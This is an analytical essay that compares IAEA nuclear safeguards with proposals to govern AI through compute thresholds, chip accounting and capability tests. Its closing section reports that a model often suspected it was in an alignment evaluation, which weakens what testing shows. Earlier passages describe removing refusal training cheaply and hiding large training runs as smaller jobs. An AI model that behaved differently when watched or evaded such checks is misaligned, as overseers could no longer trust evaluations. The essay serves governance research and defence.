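They are right about the law. Still, Iran's worry about confidentiality isn't absurd. The IAEA wants a report on the status of material and plants that two countries have bombed, and an inspection would confirm where the material and plants are. A government might withhold that information because it feared another strike or because it had moved some of the uranium to a secret plant, and inspectors can't tell which without going in. The bombing made this harder. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, calls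 the strikes a major blow to international verification as well as to Iran's programme.

In October, Grossi appealed at the Security Council for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In the November report, the IAEA said its lack of information and access "needs to be rectified with the utmost urgency". It encouraged Iran to consider gradual steps towards the inspectors' return and said it was ready to resume work at short notice. Iran replied that it remained committed to safeguards and would apply them fully when legal and actual conditions allowed.

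## 2023–2026: computing power proposed as the measurable quantity for AI

The IAEA can't enter the tunnels at Isfahan, but it can state the weight and enrichment of the material it needs to find there. No international body could do the same for advanced AI, because governments haven't agreed on what to measure. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the most advanced AI would eventually need something like an IAEA, with authority over projects above some threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. Computing power, or "compute", has since become the usual candidate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several propose controlling AI chips much as governments control fissile material.

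### Why compute is the candidate

The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants thought atomic energy was controllable because nobody could use it on a large scale without uranium. The equivalent claim about AI is that nobody can build a leading model without thousands of specialised chips. Models also depend on data and algorithms, but people can copy those easily and inspectors can't count them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make compute different. It is detectable, because large projects need buildings full of hardware and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because governments can keep chips from particular buyers. It is quantifiable, because engineers can count arithmetic operations.

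Compute also indicates what a model can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute that went into a model and its score on standard benchmarks, and reports that performance has improved predictably with compute across fifteen orders of magnitude. Newer methods have weakened this relationship, but no other input is both as informative and as easy to measure.

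A compute limit could be workable without being derived from a law of nature, as the IAEA's 8 kg figure for plutonium has been for almost fifty years. On this view, compute only has to be measurable, hard to do without and roughly correlated with the danger.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Training a language model means showing it text and adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the text well. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict one token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

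training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation on numbers with a decimal point. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the European Commission's example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens, and the result by six, gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

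The legal thresholds for the most powerful models are much higher, at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model is well over the lower threshold but only about a third of the way to the higher one. The company would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ with a model of that size. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and then only that fraction counts.)

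The formula works for someone who knows the model's size and training data, which companies often keep secret. The European Commission (2025) also accepts an estimate based on hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × top speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that training achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100, which most proposals use as a yardstick, can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. In another of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours of H100 time come to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 50%. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take about 105 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model.

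An outsider may know how many chips a company has but not how well it uses them. If 10,000 H100s ran for 100 days at 30% to 50% utilisation, the total would be between 2.6 and 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU asks developers for estimates accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, whereas the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% in a reprocessing plant's plutonium balance. The wide gap between the AI thresholds makes the looser standard less of a problem. An error of 30% either way would still leave the example model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

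### Chips as material, training runs as a process

Proposals to govern compute use two different quantities, the stock of chips and the size of a training run.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium", mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. A seller would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, though some trusted buyers would only have to report every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to check the chips against the declared inventory, helped by tamper-evident cameras like those the IAEA uses. They would also verify the disposal of old chips, so that nobody could report a chip as scrap and then sell it.

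Accounting for chips applies nuclear material accounting to objects, and is easier in one way because chips can have serial numbers and an inspector can count them like fuel assemblies. A missing chip therefore can't be a measurement error.

The supply chain also helps because it involves few companies, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. By comparison, 14 countries enrich uranium. Since October 2022, the United States has used this concentration to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, with performance thresholds that define which chips are covered.

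A training run is a process, so its closest nuclear counterpart is enrichment. FLOP resemble separative work because both measure effort. Inspectors cannot weigh a training run or seal it in a container, as they can with nuclear material. The chips look the same after the run as before, so inspectors have to use records to reconstruct what the chips did.

| | Chips | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Number of chips, or combined speed in FLOP per second | Total FLOP |
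| How an outsider learns the quantity | Serial numbers, sales records, site visits | Inference from chips, time and utilisation, or from the developer's records |
| Closest nuclear counterpart | Material in countable items | Enrichment |
| Evidence left afterwards | The chips themselves | Logs and the finished model |

Chips are not an exact match for uranium because they aren't used up when they run, which makes them more like centrifuges. But the number of chips limits how quickly anyone can complete a training run, so a rule about the number of chips can support a rule about the amount of computation used in training.

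*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives two limits that regulatory proposals often cite: 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster of that speed is about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days, so the speed limit alone would be far too high to enforce the limit on total training compute.

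### The thresholds in law

The main compute thresholds in law require developers who cross them to report, assess or publish something. None of them bans training above a given size.

| Rule | Threshold | Main consequences | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, if the model can generate text, speech, images or video | Documentation and other basic duties | Applies |
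| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notifying the EU's AI Office, assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents | Enforceable since August |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reports; registration and a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
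| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |

The example model of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore have extra duties in Europe but none under the California and New York laws.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as having systemic risk. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says the developer has two weeks to notify the AI Office. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such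 risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Governments have no similar way to contest the IAEA's categories, so a government can't get its plutonium reclassified by arguing that its engineers couldn't build a bomb.

EU legislators settled on 10²⁵ in 2023. That was roughly the scale of the largest models at the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and nobody had found a particular danger at that level. The Commission set the 10²³ figure in its guidelines of July 2025. It had first proposed 10²² and raised it after a public consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission called compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but the best test available for now.

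The 10²⁵ threshold looked outdated by the time anyone could enforce it. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local companies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly, according to Ansari. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the existing threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although it can do so without new legislation. A package of amendments in July rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and the threshold does not appear to have changed since.

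President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the 10²⁶ figure as a default until the Commerce Department defined a better one, but the order did not explain how the figure was derived. It was somewhat above the computing power used to train the largest models of the time, so it would mainly apply to the next generation. The order also covered clusters of chips with fast connections between them and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any replacement figure took effect, but 10²⁶ remained in state law, much as the IAEA's significant quantities stayed in use after being introduced as provisional.

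New York opened registration on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) sets out the duties. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours. Larger developers must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks partly by outcomes, such as a single incident that causes more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law. Illinois has passed its own law, which takes effect in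 2027.

The revenue test is a large departure from the nuclear model because the amount of computing power alone doesn't decide how closely the state watches a company. Two companies could train identical models, and only the one with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework. The test makes sense as a way to spare small companies.

Regulators also depend on developers to report the computing totals. Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States, under its old executive order, had an independent technical way to check that a reported total was accurate or that a company had reported all its training runs. Nuclear safeguards inspectors, by contrast, take their own measurements to check what states declare.

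### Treaty proposals with numbers

Some researchers want international limits that would stop training above a certain size. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing an AI agreement and found that four gave figures. One of the four is by Al Ramiah and colleagues, including Koopmanschap. Another, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The other two are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre.

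| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above | Limits on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10²⁵ FLOP | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100s), ban above 10¹⁹ (about 10,000) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s), ban above 10²⁰ (about 100,000) |

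The highest computing threshold proposed for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. By comparison, the NRDC and the IAEA disagreed by a factor of about eight over significant quantities. The AI proposals have somewhat different aims, but the gap suggests that nobody has much evidence about where the danger begins.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they use compute as "an available proxy". Al Ramiah and colleagues also choose compute, because they think safety tests will miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, while a compute limit can stop a project before those dangers exist.

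The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because they didn't expect models of that size to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and because it left some room for algorithms to improve. Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded it. Many are freely available to download and can't be recalled, so the draft instead bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train existing models further.

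Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check the training code against a list of permitted techniques. Developers could train models below 10²² FLOP without approval. Models trained below that threshold had so far appeared harmless, and few hobbyists would exceed it by accident.

All these numbers would need revising as algorithms improve, whereas the IAEA has never had to lower its plutonium figure to account for improvements in the material itself. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a more mechanical trigger, with regulators lowering the limit when a model matches an earlier model's performance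 with less compute.

### How long a hidden cluster would take

Scher and colleagues derived the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100 chips from its limits on training. They assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's top speed, and 50% utilisation. Sixteen chips would then take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the banned level. Someone with that many chips, or two ordinary AI servers, could pass the monitoring level unnoticed but would find it impractical to reach the banned one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

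This calculation serves a similar purpose to the IAEA's conversion times. The table extends it to larger clusters and adds Koopmanschap and Barten's description of what would reveal each site.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Two servers |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
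| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | About 1 megawatt; cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | About 10 megawatts; large cooling plant that satellites can usually spot |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the ban at 10²⁴ operations in under two weeks, from a building that looks much like its neighbours. Under a ban at 10²⁷, even 10,000 chips would need more than three years. A lower limit leaves a bigger safety margin, but inspectors have to look for much smaller sites.

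Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden clusters is the first part of verification to fail as limits are lowered. In the study they rely on, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. A government trying to hide chips might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 of them. They acknowledge that their estimate depends on a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

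The alternative is to account for every chip from the factory onwards, so that inspectors only have to search for those made before the treaty. Even that first inventory would be hard. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the sites it had identified held only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest and leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is about 5% of the stock and far more than a banned training run would need.

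### Checking what declared chips are doing

The argument that rules on large-scale AI training can feasibly be verified goes back to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Baker studied how inspectors had verified non-proliferation agreements, US-Soviet arms limits and nuclear test bans. In each of these three areas, the strongest widely used system had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors had missed secret programmes such as Iraq's. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI training rules would be no worse than those that nuclear verification had already overcome.

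The main difficulties would be secrecy, cost and the lack of any precedent. Companies and governments would worry about inspectors seeing valuable software, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Under the New START treaty, inspectors counted warheads beneath soft covers that hid their design. Baker roughly estimated that inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. This estimate leaves out the cost of changing the chips.

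Baker's optimism depended on engineers developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what is on them, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they could expand later. Two years after Baker wrote, the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium, a gap in the nuclear record that Baker could not have included. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol by then, so this doesn't contradict the claim about the strongest systems, but it shows that a country can leave the strongest system and keep its material.

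Three years later, Ansari assessed 20 hardware measures, rated how ready each was, and judged which would suit a treaty. The table shows nine that Ansari considers important for treaty verification, with the IAEA practices Ansari compares some of them to.

| Measure | Readiness | IAEA or nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Inspections |
| Monitoring electricity use | Usable now to find large sites | Environmental sampling |
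| Registry of chips | Near-term | Material accounting |
| Controls on chip-making equipment | Partly usable now | Restrictions on enrichment technology |
| Operation counters on chips | Needs research | – |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Needs research | – |
| A separate tamper-proof processor that checks compliance | Needs research | – |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research | – |
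| Large runs that start only with several governments' digital approval | Speculative | Two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons |

The measures closest to being ready for use count chips, locate them or control who can make them. Most of the less developed measures would determine or control what the chips are doing. Governments could therefore probably start accounting for chips with existing methods, but inspectors would still have to rely largely on what developers told them to check compliance with a limit set in FLOP.

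The H100 already has on-chip counters that record its operations, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's firmware might be able to alter them. One proposed design would add 10,000 tiny security circuits to each chip. Each circuit would stop part of the chip from working unless it kept receiving authorisation. The circuits would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors in total, but nobody has built a working prototype.

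Proof of training would work more like an audit. During a run, the chips would regularly save a snapshot of the model's parameters and record a short digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors would later collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would supply the data and code that supposedly produced them. Repeating short stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trusted would show whether the data and code did produce those fingerprints. As with the cans of plutonium, inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If 1% of the chips at a site had taken part in an undeclared run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. This assumes that the owner hasn't tampered with the chips' records, which the hardware research is supposed to ensure.

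Without such records, a developer could hide a large run by splitting it into smaller jobs. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have disguised the work as 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Software that recognises AI training from power and network use has reached 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it.

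No chip can be completely secure against a government that owns it and has a good laboratory. Ansari thinks treaty hardware should aim for the standard of an IAEA seal, which a determined state can break but not without leaving evidence. Attacking chips one at a time would also be very slow for anyone who needed thousands of them. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing would be much more dangerous, because every chip would have it.

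Time may be a bigger constraint than security. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years to get enough new chips into use. If work began at the end of 2026, this would be done between 2032 and 2034. Ansari expects governments' leverage over the few companies that make advanced chips to last until about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one.

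Until better ways to verify chip use are available, inspectors could simply check that chips are switched off, which needs no new cryptography. The draft treaty would move all clusters above 16 H100s into declared sites, with inspectors present, and switch off any chips whose use they couldn't verify. This would be very expensive for the owners, since the same chips run the AI services that more than a billion people use.

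## 2024–2026: does any AI quantity work as direct-use material does?

A limit of 16 chips or 10²⁵ operations can only do the job of the IAEA's 8 kg if the thing it counts resembles plutonium in the ways that matter. Five properties make direct-use material worth counting:

- Nobody can build the weapon without it. Every nuclear explosive needs plutonium, HEU or uranium-233.
- Few routes lead to it. A state has to enrich uranium or reprocess reactor fuel, and both take a specialised plant.
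- An inspector can measure it independently, to within about 1% even at a reprocessing plant.
- Its meaning is stable over decades. An amount of plutonium that was enough for a bomb in 1977 is still enough.
- Most civil use can do without it. Most power reactors run on LEU and need no separated plutonium.

Nuclear material doesn't have all of these properties perfectly. A 1% error at Rokkasho would be about eight SQs, and a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make HEU. But nobody has found a way to build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, and the other properties hold well enough for inspectors to plan around them.

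AI has no agreed equivalent of the bomb, which makes the comparison awkward. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) lists biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure, market manipulation, false information and a takeover of the internet among the harms that experts fear. A model that writes propaganda may need far less of every resource than one that can help design a pathogen. In the table, "dangerous AI" means a system that could substantially help to cause a mass-casualty disaster, whether or not a person is directing it.

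| | Chips | Training compute | Model weights | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can build dangerous AI without it | Partly: training takes thousands, running a model takes few | Partly: the amount required keeps falling | Yes, though a user may only need online access | Yes, almost by definition |
| Few routes lead to it | Yes | Partly | No: anyone with a copy can make another | No |
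| An inspector can measure it | Yes, for declared chips | Roughly, with the developer's records | Only to identify a known file | Partly: tests can show an ability but not rule it out |
| Stable meaning | No | No | Partly | Yes in principle, but tests wear out |
| Most civil use can do without it | No | Mostly | No | Depends on the capability |

### Chips

Advanced chips are about as hard to make as fissile material, easier to count, and concentrated in a few countries. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions (groups of data centres that rent out computing), and only 30 of those offer AI chips there. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%.

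Between October 2024 and May 2025, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, that would be around 5,000 chips. A single buyer who put them all in one building could have reached 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training at that level. There is no sign that anyone did this, but the network smuggled far more chips than the amount inspectors would need to worry about.

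The bigger difficulty is civil use. A power station can run on uranium that will never explode, but a company offering a harmless AI service needs the same chips as one training a dangerous model. Ordinary consumer chips are a poor counterpart to LEU. No amount of LEU at 5% will explode, but enough weak chips can together do the work of stronger ones, although they are slower and waste more time passing data to each other. Gomes cites a warning that buyers who can't get the best chips have a reason to use larger numbers of worse ones.

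Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. Free software already lets people run compressed models on home computers. A perfect register of data-centre chips could therefore slow the training of new models, but it would do little to limit the use of models people have already downloaded.

### Training compute

Training compute seems closer to direct-use material when it comes to civil use, because most people who use AI never train a large model. A hospital or a bakery can use a model trained by someone else, much as a country can buy reactor fuel without owning an enrichment plant. Only tens of models are near or above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a rule at that level affects few companies directly.

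Its main weakness is that the same number of operations buys more each year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024, from language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continues:

compute needed after t months = compute needed at the start × 2^(−t ÷ 8)

Epoch's uncertainty range for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months. The table applies this range to an ability that initially takes 10²⁵ FLOP.

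| Time since the start | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 years | 6.8 × 10²² | 4.4 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 years | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 5.5 × 10²² | 5.1 × 10²³ |

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 fit the middle column. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later, outperformed the original GPT-4 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a seventh as much. Halving every eight months would predict a sixth. This is only one pair, and dangerous abilities may not follow the average. But a regulator who wanted to keep a fixed ability out of reach would have to lower the compute limit every year without knowing by how much, since the fast and slow estimates differ by a factor of about 200 after five years.

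The statistical link between compute and ability is also looser than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its benchmark scores. If the models are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude of compute, a 95% correlation still allows a typical error of about threefold in the compute that goes with a given score. Over fifteen orders of magnitude, the typical error is nearly thirtyfold. The correlation is good enough to predict that a model trained with a thousand times more compute will be better, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a model just under a compute threshold is safe.

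Prices for using AI have fallen even faster than training requirements, a distinction that Gomes stresses and people sometimes miss. According to the figures Gomes cites, the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Across tasks and performance levels, prices have dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Hardware costs fell by only about 30% a year, enough to explain a twofold drop over those two years, so most of the change must have come from smaller models, better software and thinner profit margins. Although these savings are in use, they still weaken a limit on training, because more people can run whatever someone has already trained.

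Distillation gets round the limit more directly. A developer has a strong model, the "teacher", answer many questions and then trains a smaller model on the answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly from its R1 reasoning model, to train smaller models this way. The version with 32 billion parameters solved 73% of the problems on a hard mathematics competition, against 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had put through large-scale trial-and-error training instead. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and the company went through them twice, the usual formula gives:

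6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.6 × 10¹⁰) = about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is below every threshold in the laws and treaty proposals described above, including the 10²² at which the strictest one starts monitoring. Distillation still requires somebody to have trained the teacher and the smaller model's starting version, which takes far more compute. A limit on large runs would therefore still slow progress at the frontier. But once a capable teacher exists, the compute used in the next run is a poor predictor of what that run will produce.

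Developers also use compute after the initial training. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process rewards correct answers. A rule can include this compute in the training total if developers report it. Compute used when the model is run is harder to include. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 400 billion parameters could generate 100 million tokens of reasoning on one problem for 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is less than 1/400,000 of the compute used to train the example model in the previous section, but it may allow a model to complete a task it would otherwise fail.

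Enrichment has no comparable loophole. Better centrifuges have reduced the electricity and floor space a plant needs, but with the same feed and tails assays, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% still takes as much separative work as it did in 1945.

### Model weights

A model's weights are the billions of parameters that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model, and nobody can use a dangerous model unless somebody has its weights. Weights therefore resemble weapon material more closely than chips or training compute do.

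Nuclear accounting works because material removed from a site is missing from its inventory. If a thief copies a model's weights, the original file stays where it was and the accounts still balance. Stored at two bytes per parameter, a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and would take about 11 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second.

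An inspector can check whether a file matches a known model by comparing their digital fingerprints, but altering a single parameter changes the fingerprint. An inspector also can't tell what a model can do from the size or appearance of its file. By 2025 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than two million models, many of them modified versions of others.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but these safeguards are easy to remove. According to Gomes, researchers removed them with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that it took only minutes and a few dozen examples. In nuclear terms, a model trained to refuse is much closer to MOX than to blended-down uranium, because a routine process can recover the dangerous part. That process also uses too little compute for any compute threshold to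 catch it.

Weights are therefore worth guarding, though they are poorly suited to inspection. A government could require companies to protect their most capable models as it requires them to protect HEU. But it would need some other measure to decide which models those were, and the rule would no longer protect a model once a company released its weights. In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article that Gibbons quotes, Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, who both work on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a general capability that others can use and improve.

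### Measured capability

Testing what a model can do avoids most of these problems. If a small distilled model can carry out a serious cyberattack, a good test will detect this, however little compute went into the model. The best-known measure comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

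Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. At that rate they grow about tenfold a year, so a limit set at ten times the current longest horizon would last about twelve months.

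A time horizon has a stable meaning in the sense that a day of skilled human work will be the same thing in ten years, whereas 10²⁵ FLOP will produce something quite different. But the test keeps changing. In January METR (2026) acknowledged that even its updated collection had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, and that the exercise had shown how much it matters to define which tasks the measure covers. An inspector whose scale only goes up to 10 kg couldn't weigh a 50 kg cylinder, but could buy a bigger scale, while METR has to invent harder tasks and find people to spend days doing them.

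A single time horizon also leaves out differences in ability between kinds of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that depended more on judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same systems can work through a day-long programming task. Some dangerous projects might depend on judgment and others mostly on programming, so a single time horizon could overstate the risk from the first kind and understate it for the second.

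The choice of a 50% success rate also depends on the threat. If an attacker can easily try again, a model that succeeds 5% of the time is good enough, because 60 independent attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. The IAEA made a similar choice when it decided which bomb-maker to plan for, and it too picked one standard for everyone.

In a recent example, Anthropic, an American AI company, uses a capability threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met when AI capabilities are advancing twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI's own contribution is a plausible cause. METR spent months inside the company investigating. Its central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times,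 according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic already has, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Both positions are reasonable because the threshold is 2 and the range is 1.3 to 3, and this ambiguity is a weakness in the threshold. By contrast, nobody had to argue about whether Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium in June 2025 held more than 25 kg of uranium-235.

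Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. The IAEA also keeps a great deal confidential, so secrecy alone isn't disqualifying. But METR had come to measure something close to how a company makes its product better than its rivals', which the IAEA doesn't need to know to weigh a cylinder.

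### A model may know that it is being tested

When inspectors open a random sample of plutonium cans, their chance of finding an empty one depends only on how many cans are empty and how many they open. This holds only because the contents of a can do not change in response to the inspection.

AI models increasingly notice when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure therefore bears more on behaviour than on ability. It does not prove that the model behaved differently because of its suspicion, but it makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

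A test is weaker evidence of safety if the model can suspect it is being tested, and a worst-case calculation gives some idea of how much weaker. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does, evaluators would need about 300 cases in which it suspects nothing for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If the model suspects nothing in only 4% of cases, they would have to run about 7,500 in total. This also assumes they can tell from the model's written reasoning whether it suspects a test.

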